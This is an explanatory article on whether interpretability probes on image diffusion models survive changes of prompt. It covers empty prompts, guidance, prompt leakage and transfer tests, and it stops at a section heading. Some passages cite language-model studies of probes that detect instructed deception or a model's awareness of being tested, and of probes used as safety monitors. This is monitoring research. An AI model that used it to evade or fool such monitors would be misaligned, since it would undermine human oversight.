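# Do interpretability probes on image generators still work when the prompt changes?

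## How probes read an image generator, and what an empty prompt is

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most well-known ones are diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activation. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on activations to recover some property of the picture, such as the direction the camera points or whether the content is unsafe. The generator stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change while researchers train the probe.

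Probes give evidence about what information a generator holds internally. They can also serve as tools that need little compute, for example to flag an unsafe picture before it is complete. For both uses, the difficulty is that a generator's activations depend on the prompt as well as on the picture, so a probe fitted on one kind of prompt may misread the activations that another kind produces. The prompt condition is the kind of text the generator receives while its activations are recorded. It can be empty, generic ("a photo"), descriptive, or a phrase that names the property the probe is meant to detect.

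### From noise to picture

Training begins with a real picture $x_0$ and some random noise $\epsilon$. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, write the mixture of the two as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where the constant $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so that a late $t$ means almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict $\epsilon$. Training pushes down the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise. To generate a new picture, a sampling program starts from pure noise, runs the network, uses the predicted noise to compute a slightly cleaner image, and repeats. Peebles and Xie took 250 such steps when they measured quality. Many newer models use a simpler recipe that mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. Esser,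 Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, adopted it and had the network predict the difference $\epsilon - x_0$ instead of the noise.

Most of these networks work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate autoencoder produces (256 × 256 pixels in three colours becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell). A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. From here on, $z$ stands for the noisy image, whether the network receives it as pixels or as a compressed grid.

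Two network designs dominate. The older one, the U-Net, is convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the grid. It shrinks the grid through several levels of resolution and then enlarges it again. The newer one, the diffusion transformer, cuts the grid into small patches, turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers), and sends all the tokens through a stack of similar blocks without changing the resolution. In each block, an attention layer gives every token a weighted average of information from the other tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Peebles and Xie's largest model has 28 blocks. With patches of 2 × 2 cells, it turns a small picture into 256 tokens of 1,152 numbers each, so one block's activation is nearly 300,000 numbers. Someone probing a transformer has to choose only a layer, while someone probing a U-Net also has to choose a resolution.

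### Where the text enters

A text encoder, usually a separate network trained beforehand, converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors. The older way of feeding these to the image network is cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced for the U-Net that became Stable Diffusion. Each image location produces a query vector, each text token produces a key and a value, and the layer computes weights

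$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}\right),$$

with $d_k$ the length of a key. Each image location then receives the average of the text values under its own weights. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes these layers as sitting at several resolution levels of the U-Net, while the step number comes in separately through the normalisation layers. The softmax has a consequence that will matter shortly: the weights always add up to one. An image location cannot decline to take anything from the text, even when there is no text to speak of.

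Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use joint attention instead, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence where every token can attend to every other. The text vectors therefore pick up information from the image and change from layer to layer, whereas under cross-attention they stay the same throughout. Esser and colleagues also combine a single vector summarizing the whole text with the step number, and use the result to rescale the activations in every block.

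An activation at layer $\ell$ is a function $h_\ell(z, t, c)$ of the noisy image $z$, the step $t$ and the encoded prompt $c$. If $c$ changes while $z$ and $t$ stay fixed, activations can change in the first layer that uses the prompt and in every layer after it. The only unaffected layers are the few in a U-Net that come before any cross-attention.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand pictures with known labels. The researcher runs the generator on each, stores the activation at one layer, and often averages it over positions so that each picture yields a single vector $h$. A linear probe predicts the label as

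$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b,$$

a weighted sum plus a constant. For a numerical property such as an angle, fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error. For a yes-or-no property the same sum goes through a logistic function, which squeezes it into a probability. The score has to come from pictures that played no part in the fitting.

Regression probes usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no properties, a common score is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but can hide a failure. If a new prompt raises all the probe's outputs by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but an alarm with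 a fixed threshold may go off far too often.

Linear probes are popular because they are too weak to work out a property for themselves, as a large network trained on activations might. A weighted sum can only pick up what the layer already represents along some direction. Even so, a good score does not show that the generator uses the information. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change can make activations more useful to someone reading them while making the generator worse. The paper measures how well activations match the same part of an object across two pictures. Matching quality followed the usual pattern of rising with depth, peaking, and falling again. When the researchers switched off part of the computation in the early layers, the matching score went up, even though the generator's own prediction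 error got worse, from 0.3852 to 0.4176.

This literature also uses the word "probe" for a method that involves no trained predictor. Mu (2026), in *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, injects disturbances into a generator and measures how the pictures change. In all 23 models Mu tested, shifting the average of the text encoder's output changed the pictures more than rescaling that output or adding random variation to it.

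### Two ways of collecting activations

The first way to collect activations starts from an existing picture. The researcher picks a step $t$, adds the matching amount of noise and runs the network once. Meng and colleagues collect activations this way because it reproduces the conditions of training. The picture's label is known in advance, and the researcher can choose any prompt. If the researcher runs the same noisy picture with an empty prompt, a generic phrase and a full caption, any difference between the three activations comes from the text alone.

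The second way records activations during a full generation. There is no labeled photograph to start from, so the label has to come from the finished picture or the prompt. The prompt also affects the activation both directly, as an input to the current step, and indirectly, through the noisy image. By the tenth step, that image has been shaped by nine earlier steps that each used the prompt, so the activation is $h_\ell(z_t(c), t, c)$. Using an empty prompt for a single pass at that step removes the direct influence but not the indirect one. Restarting the whole generation with an empty prompt removes both, but produces a different picture.

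Studies that use different methods are therefore not directly comparable, even when they all report scores "without a prompt".

### Classifier-free guidance

It is not obvious that a text-to-image model should be able to handle an empty prompt at all. The ability comes from a sampling trick that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to make pictures follow their condition more closely. At each step the sampler runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the condition $c$ and once with a null input $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

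$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing).$$

Peebles and Xie write the same expression as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$, with $s = 1 + w$. If the prompted pass predicts 0.5 for one grid cell and the unprompted pass predicts 0.3, then at $s = 5$ the sampler uses $0.3 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.3$, a value neither pass produced. At $s = 1$ the unprompted terms cancel, leaving ordinary sampling.

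The second term is only meaningful if the network is trained to handle $\varnothing$. One could train a separate unconditional network for it, which *Generative Models* (2026), another textbook, calls the naive version. Ho and Salimans instead trained one network to make both predictions, by randomly replacing the condition with the null input. They tried this on 10%, 20% and 50% of training examples. The 50% model was consistently worse and the other two were about equal, so they concluded that unconditional prediction needs only a small part of the network's capacity. Their conditions were class labels such as "malamute", but text-to-image models use the same method with captions.

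A model trained this way has processed many noisy versions of real images with the null input in place of their captions. This is the best argument for probing under an empty prompt, because the model has been trained on such inputs and must rely on the image alone. A model that always received captions in training would still produce an output for an empty prompt, but its training would not have covered that case.

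Guided generation also produces two activations at every step, $h_\ell(z_t,t,c)$ and $h_\ell(z_t,t,\varnothing)$, and some of the safety detectors discussed later subtract one from the other. However, both come from the same $z_t$, which guidance has already shaped. Guidance can also make images less like ordinary photographs. In one experiment by Ho and Salimans, slight guidance ($w = 0.1$) improved a standard measure of distance from real pictures from 1.80 to 1.55 (lower is better), but $w = 4$ worsened it to 26.22. They also noticed saturated colours in strongly guided samples. For a probe fitted on noised photographs, this shift adds to any change of prompt.

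### What an empty prompt contains

"Empty" means different things in different generators, and in most of them the network still receives something.

Many image generators use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *DiG-IN* (2023), a method that uses a diffusion model to study image classifiers, defines the null input as the CLIP encoding of the empty string. CLIP encoders work with a fixed 77 positions. Hugging Face's *lpw stable diffusion xl*, a community script, fills them with a start marker, up to 75 pieces of text, and an end marker, then repeats the end marker in any remaining positions. In that layout, an empty string becomes one start marker followed by 76 end markers. The encoder turns these into the same 77 vectors every time, and cross-attention averages over them as it would for a sentence, so an empty prompt still gives the generator a constant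 input.

Whether the filler is neutral depends on the generator. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six generators with 500 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The experimenters replaced either the prompt's own tokens or its padding (the filler positions) with padding encoded without a prompt, then compared the resulting pictures with normal ones. In Stable Diffusion 2, whose text encoder stayed frozen during training, the padding hardly mattered. Pictures made from the words alone had almost the same distribution as the normal ones (a distance of 0.02), while pictures made from the padding alone were far off (31.09). In a model whose LLaMA text encoder had been adapted for image generation, pictures made from the padding alone were closer to the normal ones (0.48) than pictures made from the words alone (7.37).

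In FLUX, the third case, the encoder leaves the padding nearly blank, but joint attention fills it in during the diffusion steps. When the experimenters kept only the padding that had run alongside the full prompt, the images had a similarity of 0.72 to the normal ones, compared with 0.46 for a control that used only clean padding. The experimenters suggest that FLUX uses these positions as registers, spare slots for storing information during the computation. Probing studies therefore cannot treat the text positions of a joint-attention model as text-only, and an empty prompt has a whole row of these slots.

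Other generators use zeros instead of an encoded empty string. In their experiments, Esser and colleagues trained with three text encoders and set each encoder's output to zero independently, with a probability of 46.4%. All three outputs are zero about 10% of the time ($0.464^3 \approx 0.10$), and those steps train the unconditional model. An encoded empty string is a different input, and the procedure does not designate it as the null. SDXL, a U-Net model with two CLIP encoders, can use both versions at once. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, a default setting zeroes the embeddings on the negative side of guidance, which normally serves as the null. The setting does not affect the main prompt, so an empty string there still produces encoded markers. Two papers could therefore both report an "empty prompt" on SDXL but use different vectors.

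Ideogram 4 goes further and uses a second transformer just for the unprompted pass, which receives zeroed text features, according to Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* page. The two passes run through different networks, so there is no reason to expect a direction found in one to mean anything in the other.

Generators that take class labels have a null class. In the models of Peebles and Xie, it is an embedding, learned during training, that stands for "no label". Using it may not remove all information about the class if the network has another input. *PixelDiT2* (2026) describes a generator that receives both a class label and "grounding" tokens derived from DINO, a network that recognises image content. If only the label is dropped, the supposedly unconditional branch can still get information about the class from the grounding tokens. The remedy was to drop both during training. A measure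 of image quality (lower is better) then kept improving to the end of training, reaching 1.46. With the grounding tokens left in place, it stalled at 1.54 and then worsened to 1.555. Anyone who labels a set of activations "unconditional" should check every input, not only the class label.

### Template text that stays when the prompt is gone

The newest generators replace CLIP with a large language model. These models take input formatted as a conversation, so the generator wraps each prompt in fixed template text. Qwen-Image puts a system message before the prompt, asking for a description of the image's colours, shapes and other features, and adds markers after the prompt that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. After encoding, it discards the template text before the prompt but passes the five template tokens after it to the image network. With an empty prompt, those five tokens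 are the whole text input. FLUX.2 discards nothing, so its empty prompt consists of 33 template tokens, most of them from an English instruction about how to reason about image descriptions.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied what these leftover tokens do. They worked mainly with Qwen-Image and its update Qwen-Image-2512, and repeated parts of the analysis on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo. On 553 short prompts about objects, 76% of the attention from Qwen-Image's image tokens to text went to the five template tokens, compared with 92% on FLUX.2 and 67% on Krea-2-Turbo. On longer prompts, averaging 82 tokens, the template's share on Qwen-Image fell to 29%, though each template token still received about seven times as much attention as each prompt token.

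High attention does not prove that a token carries meaning, so Li and colleagues next changed the tokens directly. They found that the template tokens carry very little meaning at the encoder's output. Replacing one prompt's template tokens with another's did not change the object in the picture. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and substituted the average into 40 new ones; the median similarity between the new picture and the original was 0.99. A few pictures changed completely, and these tended to become a generic portrait of a person, the same portrait that an empty prompt produces. Li and colleagues attribute this default subject to the number of people in captioned training photographs.

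Li and colleagues ran one denoising step for "An apple" and one for "A banana", then copied the attention computations inside the image network from the banana run into the apple run, one attention head at a time. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and this model has 1,440 of them. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt, the copying did not produce a banana, and the image drifted toward the default portrait. When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple turned into a banana after they had copied about 18% of the heads.

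Li and colleagues then used masking to test where the template tokens get their content. The apple remained when they prevented the template tokens from attending to the prompt, but disappeared within the first two blocks when they prevented them from attending to the image tokens. They propose that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first block, the template tokens copy it from there in the second, and later layers retrieve it from the template tokens.

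The claim that template tokens hold the meaning is somewhat too strong. The head transplant copied the computations of the image tokens along with those of the text, so it cannot show on its own where the apple was stored. An experiment in the appendix gives clearer evidence because it copied the two kinds of text token separately. Copying only the template tokens' computations from the banana run destroyed the apple early on, while copying only the prompt tokens' left it almost untouched until nearly all the blocks had been swapped. Neither swap ever produced a banana. Li and colleagues accept that part of the object's identity sits in the prompt tokens and especially in the image tokens. The transplants and the masking also used only one denoising step of a model distilled to run in two. It is safer to conclude that the template tokens are necessary for preserving the object but do not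 store it alone.

The template tokens that remain when the prompt is empty still matter for probing. Li and colleagues fitted no probes, but their masking result suggests that these tokens collect their content from the image, which they can still do without a prompt. If Qwen-Image processes a noised photograph of an apple with no prompt, "apple" could well be encoded in tokens that nominally only mark the start of the assistant's turn. A researcher who averages activations over all positions, including text, would unknowingly include that information.

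### Generators that never run an unprompted pass

Two passes per step take twice as much computation as one, so some developers use distillation, training a network to produce in one pass what guidance produces in two. Mu and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* both describe FLUX.1-dev, one of the most studied open generators, as guidance-distilled. The *cfg scale* page in the vendor Runware's documentation states that FLUX needs only one pass per step. The guidance scale that users set for FLUX is a number the network takes as another input.

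A FLUX.1-dev pipeline on Hugging Face sets the built-in guidance scale to 3.5 by default and the scale for two-pass guidance to 1.0. Hugging Face's FLUX pipeline code ignores the negative prompt unless the two-pass scale is above 1, so there is no unprompted pass at default settings. The documentation's example for FLUX.1-schnell, a related model distilled to need very few steps, sets the guidance scale to zero. For FLUX.2, another software package, DiffSynth-Studio, also defaults to a scale of 1 and uses two-pass guidance only above that.

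A researcher can still run these models separately on an empty string, or raise the two-pass scale, which takes extra computation. But a method that compares the two passes requires one of these extra steps, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 already runs both passes under ordinary guidance. The argument that an empty prompt is a familiar input for the network is also weaker here. It relies on the network having been trained with dropped captions, and distillation is a further round of training that may or may not have included them.

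## How a change of prompt alters a probe's score

Once a researcher has fitted a probe, its weights $w$ and constant $b$ stay the same, so a new prompt can affect the score only by changing the activation. Suppose a picture produces the activation $h$ under the prompt condition used for fitting and $h+\delta$ under another. The score $s = w\cdot h + b$ then becomes

$$s' = w\cdot(h+\delta) + b = s + w\cdot\delta.$$

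The new prompt changes the probe's score by $w\cdot\delta$. This change can be zero even when $\delta$ is large because, as Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, movement in any direction perpendicular to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. An activation of 1,152 numbers has 1,151 independent directions perpendicular to $w$. If $\delta$ pointed in a random direction, typically only about 3% of its length would lie along $w$. But prompts don't push activations in random directions, and a prompt about the property the probe measures may well push them along $w$.

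The shift $\delta$ also varies from picture to picture. One part is the same for all pictures, another differs between pictures that have the property and pictures that lack it, and the rest is specific to each picture. These parts harm the probe in different ways, and some of the harm is easy to correct.

### A worked example

A probe for a yes-or-no property might have a threshold of 0 and give an average score of +1 to pictures that have the property and −1 to pictures that lack it. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the scores within each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (spread) of 0.5. A picture then falls on the wrong side of the threshold only if its score is at least two standard deviations from its class average, toward the threshold. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the probe is 97.7% accurate.

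AUROC follows from a formula that Tsatsos derives,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Here $d' = 2/0.5 = 4$, so AUROC is 0.998. The table shows what various shifts do to the same probe.

| Effect of the new prompt | Class averages | Spread | Accuracy | AUROC |
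|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Adds 1 to every score | +2 and 0 | 0.5 | 75.0% | 0.998 |
| Moves each average 0.5 toward the other | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| Adds a different random amount to each score | +1 and −1 | 0.71 | 92.1% | 0.977 |
| Moves activations perpendicular to $w$ | +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Names the correct class | +2 and −2 | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1.000 |

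When every score rises by 1, half of the pictures without the property score above the threshold, and accuracy drops to 75%. The ranking of the pictures stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. Raising the threshold to 1 restores the original accuracy. A researcher can work out this correction without new labels by comparing the average score under each prompt, provided the mix of pictures is the same.

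Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a real case in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, not an image generator. They fitted 243 linear probes at the point where the puzzle's clues end, each to detect whether a particular digit already appears in a particular row, column or box, and then applied the same probes later in the solution. They counted a group of related predictions as correct only if every prediction in it was right. By this measure, accuracy fell toward zero as the grid filled up, but AUROC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the drop to the fixed threshold. The growing number of digits on the board could not have caused it alone, because a threshold that separates two classes perfectly still does so when one class becomes more common. The scores must have moved relative to the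 threshold while keeping their order.

A shift that brings the classes closer together is worse, because changing the threshold cannot undo it. With averages of +0.5 and −0.5, this $w$ can reach at most 84.1% accuracy. If the averages swap places, AUROC falls to 0.002 and the probe ranks nearly every pair of pictures in the wrong order. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measures such effects in language models. It takes the vector between a model's activations for supporting a statement and for refuting it, and compares that vector with and without added context. The angle between the two vectors gives the change of direction, and the ratio of their lengths shows whether the context moved the two answers further apart or closer together. The same calculation would work for an image generator under two prompts.

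The row with random amounts covers the part of the shift that differs from picture to picture. It widens both bell curves, so they overlap more even though their averages haven't moved. In a real prompt shift, the balance between shared and individual movement can depend on the layer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the same 400 inputs under differently worded instructions, then divided the typical movement of a single activation by the movement of the average activation. This ratio equals 1 if all the activations move together. It was 1.05 at layer 4 and 1.24 at layer 32, so in that model a corrected threshold would compensate for more of the shift in early layers than in late ones.

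A shift perpendicular to $w$ does not change any score, even if the shift is large and easy to detect. Suppose a new prompt moves all activations 10 units along a perpendicular direction in which they normally vary by 0.5. A second classifier, trained to tell which prompt the generator received, would almost never make a mistake, but the original probe would work as well as before. So even when a classifier can tell prompts apart from the activations, like the one in a later section that separates generic from explicit prompts, a probe for something else may still work.

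Researchers score probes for numerical properties, such as camera direction, with $R^2$, which, unlike AUROC, falls when all the predictions shift away from the labels by the same amount. If the predictions had no average error before, adding a constant equal to $k$ standard deviations of the labels lowers $R^2$ by $k^2$. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.90 drops to 0.65 when all its predictions shift by half a standard deviation, and to −0.10 when they shift by a whole one. The correlation between predictions and labels is the same in all three cases. A very low or negative $R^2$ after a change of prompt can therefore come from an offset that a new constant $b$ would remove, so the correlation is worth checking before concluding that the information has gone.

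### When the prompt supplies the answer

In the last row of the table, the prompt names the correct class. This pushes each average one unit further from the threshold and raises accuracy above 99.9%. The added unit comes entirely from the text, and the generator isn't handling the image any better. The probe adds the contributions from the text and the image, so its output doesn't show how much came from each. This is prompt leakage, in which a probe scores well because the prompt supplied the answer rather than because the model derived it from the image.

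Testing with deliberately false prompts exposes a problem that correct prompts alone would not reveal. If naming the right class in the prompt shifts the probe's score one unit in the right direction, naming the wrong class could well shift it one unit in the wrong direction. The average scores for both classes would then be 0, and AUROC would fall to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Another way to control for leakage is to ask about details the prompt leaves open. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, recorded partway through generation. Some questions were about details in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing when the prompt mentions a bicycle, and others were about details the prompt left out,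 such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a".

A language model that received only the prompt, with no activations at all, answered roughly 80–90% of the questions about prompt details correctly. A high score on such questions is therefore no evidence that a reader has extracted anything from the image. At step 6 of 28, the activation reader of Yamamoto and colleagues answered 55.3% of them, and 66.6% of the questions that the prompt left open. When they gave it activations belonging to other pictures, the figures were 22.2% and 37.5%. (Another language model judged the answers, and a second judge agreed with it about nine times in ten.)

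The open questions are a better test because they concern details the prompt doesn't mention. A prompt can still hint at such details. For example, a prompt about a ski resort makes white ground likely. But the activation reader outscored the prompt-only model on these questions at every step that Yamamoto and colleagues tested. It also outscored a vision model that received both the prompt and the unfinished picture, so the activations must have held some information about the image in progress that was not in the text. The reader was a network with eight billion parameters, so these results don't show whether a linear probe could have extracted that information.

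A researcher can easily repeat the prompt-only comparison for a linear probe by training a second classifier on the encoded prompt alone and checking how much the activations add. Tsatsos did this for probes that detect harmful requests to language models. On requests written so that alarming words appear in both classes, the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On requests from other sources, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model, so a probe that clearly beats the text-only classifier on one set of prompts may barely beat it on another. With an empty prompt, the text-only classifier can only guess, because every picture has the same text.

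### The direct and the indirect route

So far $\delta$ has stood for any change in the activation. During a full generation, it combines the prompt's direct influence on the current pass with its indirect influence through the noisy image. Write $z_c$ for the noisy image that prompt $c$ has produced by step $t$, and $c'$ for a new prompt. The total change in the activation is

$$h(z_{c'},t,c') - h(z_c,t,c) = \underbrace{h(z_{c'},t,c') - h(z_{c'},t,c)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{h(z_{c'},t,c) - h(z_c,t,c)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

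The direct part compares two prompts on one noisy image, and the indirect part compares two noisy images under one prompt. A researcher can measure both with three passes through the model, running each prompt on its own image and the old prompt on the new image. Measuring the direct part on the old image instead would give a somewhat different split, because a prompt's effect depends on the image. The indirect part is zero for noised photographs, because changing the prompt doesn't change the image.

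A change of prompt can strongly affect a probe's score indirectly, by changing the image being generated. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) switched prompts partway through generation in five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-α. A run might start with "a realistic photo of a person" and continue from some step onward with "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judged whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this for every step and many random starts, and found how late in generation a switch could still add each concept to the picture.

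Style, weather and time of day became fixed early in the process, age and gender around the middle, and accessories mostly later still. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, an accessory first requested about halfway through still appeared in half of the pictures. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be requested earlier than ordinary ones. An older study, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), had a similar result. It replaced the prompt's end marker, which carries much of the prompt's information, with one from a different prompt at various points in a 50-step generation. It found that the marker's information had reached the picture within the first few steps.

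Switching the prompt late in generation changes the activations directly, but the picture still follows the old prompt. A researcher who labels the picture by the new prompt will therefore mislabel it.

Activations also carry over from step to step. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step generation and tried to predict each activation from the one ten steps earlier. A linear formula accounted for 67% of the variation at the later points. This doesn't cleanly measure the indirect route, because the layer takes in the prompt directly and the prompt was the same at both points. Some of the predictability may therefore come from the constant text rather than the image.

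There is some evidence that the direct route weakens as the image forms. Yamamoto and colleagues estimated how much each part of Stable Diffusion 3.5 contributed to their reader's answers. The share that attention heads contributed through text tokens fell across steps 6, 13 and 21. They suggest that the network relies less on the prompt once the image contains less noise. If the same holds for linear probes, changing the prompt during a single late pass should affect the score less than changing it during a single early pass. However, their estimate covers one generator and one unusual reader, so it cannot replace measuring $w\cdot\delta$ at the step in question.

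### Frozen transfer, refitting and the full grid

Researchers can test a probe on a new prompt condition by applying the old probe unchanged (frozen transfer) or by training a new probe under each condition and comparing the scores (refitting). The full test combines both in a grid, with one row for each training condition and one column for each test condition. Refitting fills only the diagonal, where the two conditions match, and frozen transfer fills the other cells.

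An invented example shows how much the scores on the diagonal can leave out. In the worked example above, the class name shifted scores along the probe's existing direction. Suppose instead that it has its own direction, so that each activation consists of an image number and a text number. The image number averages +1 for pictures with the property and −1 for those without. The text number averages 0 with an empty prompt, +2 when the prompt says the property is present and −2 when it says the property is absent. Both numbers have a spread of 0.5. A probe trained with empty prompts uses only the image number. A probe trained with correct prompts gives the text number twice the weight of the image number, because the classes are twice as far apart on the text number. The AUROC scores are as follows.

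| Training condition | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with correct class named | Tested with wrong class named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Correct class named | 0.897 | 1.000 | below 0.001 |

The grid shows that the two probes measure different things. The probe trained with empty prompts follows the picture and works under every prompt tested. The probe trained with prompts that name the property mostly follows the text and loses accuracy when the text is removed, so transfer in one direction is not evidence of transfer in the other. Refitting alone would miss this difference, because the refitted probes score 0.998 with empty prompts and 1.000 with prompts that name the property.

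Refitting a probe on activations from the new prompt tests whether any linear probe can recover the property there, so it suits claims about what information the activations contain. Frozen transfer tests whether the original weights and threshold still work. This matters to anyone who uses the probe as a monitor and cannot control what users type. If refitting succeeds but frozen transfer fails, the information is still present, but in another direction or on the other side of the old threshold. If both fail, the new prompt may have removed the information, made it non-linear, or left too few examples to find it.

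Kniazev and Fijalkow built a similar grid for layers instead of prompts, training their Sudoku probes on each layer and testing them on every other layer without refitting. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers, while those trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on the others in that range. These results let them conclude that a stable representation forms at layer 4, which they could not have established by testing each probe only on its own layer.

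A grid shows the effect of the prompt only if nothing else changes between its columns. For noised photographs, the picture, noise and step must all stay the same. Yamamoto and colleagues found that each of their probes did best at or near the step it was trained on and worse at distant ones, so a change of step could also change the score. Each photograph must also be used only in training or only in testing. If a photograph appears in training with an empty prompt and in testing with a caption, the probe may score well by matching the photograph.

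Researchers can also easily refit part of a probe by accident. They often standardise activations before fitting, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. When Tsatsos transferred probes from one language model to another, he kept the old model's averages and spreads. Recalculating the averages on the new activations would have removed any shift shared by all the activations before the probe was applied. Recalculation can be a sensible repair, but the resulting score shows only that the probe works after adjustment. Thresholds need the same care, as discussed later for safety detectors.

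### How refitted and frozen probes disagree in language models

The clearest evidence that these choices matter comes from 2026 studies of language models, not image generators. In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model has instructions to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true value on ally conversations only and tested them on rival conversations, under 14 different wordings of the instruction to deceive. Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, and the lowest scores would suggest that some wordings had reversed how the model represents the value. But a single frozen probe, fitted under one reference wording, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival conversations,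 although both had been perfect on unseen ally conversations.

Both probes used the same activations, so the gap came entirely from how they were fitted. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are identical, so the training data cannot determine which one a probe follows. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the answer instead of the true value ranks the conversations backwards. The second row of the invented grid has the same flaw. If every caption in a training set correctly names what is in the picture, the data cannot determine whether a probe follows the picture or the caption. In a related version of the game, Jayabahu fitted probes on ally and rival conversations together. These probes reached 1.000 at the final layer in every configuration of the main comparison, though they had about twice as much training data. For an image generator,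 the equivalent would be to fit the probe on mismatched captions as well as correct ones.

Frozen probes are not always more trustworthy than refitted ones. When the model had to work out the secret value by comparing two quantities, one frozen probe's score fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu also concedes that in the main experiments, where the prompt states the value outright, the probes may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The high scores don't rule out this prompt leakage.

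The wording used to fit a probe can affect its score more than any other choice a researcher makes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained about 2,000 probes to detect deception and tested them all on the same data. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the training facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the training facts for 2.5%. When they repeated the experiment on a larger model, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

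In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built probes to detect whether a language model registers that it is being tested, using 36 combinations of wordings around identical task text. Two probe directions fitted with the same wordings but different tasks were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.9995, while two fitted with different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Tsatsos shows that if both classes form round clouds, a probe tilted by an angle $\theta$ keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them. By this formula, a 68-degree tilt would lower the AUROC of the probe in the worked example from 0.998 to about 0.86. The actual drop may be smaller, since the probes that Tsatsos transferred to distilled models kept 88–98% of the separation, compared with the 82–86% expected from their angles.

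Noël's results also suggest that the grid should include several wordings. Adding wordings made comparisons between models considerably more reliable, while adding tasks barely helped. A study that uses only the phrase "a photo" as its generic prompt has tested one wording, even if it uses thousands of pictures.

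## Scene geometry: camera direction and depth read under different prompts

Prompts rarely mention camera direction, so prompt leakage isn't much of a worry for a probe that reads it. Ding (2026) tested how changing the prompt affects such a probe on PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, as part of *Beyond the Training Cameras*, a larger study of how vision models encode viewing direction.

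### Two spheres that stay in place

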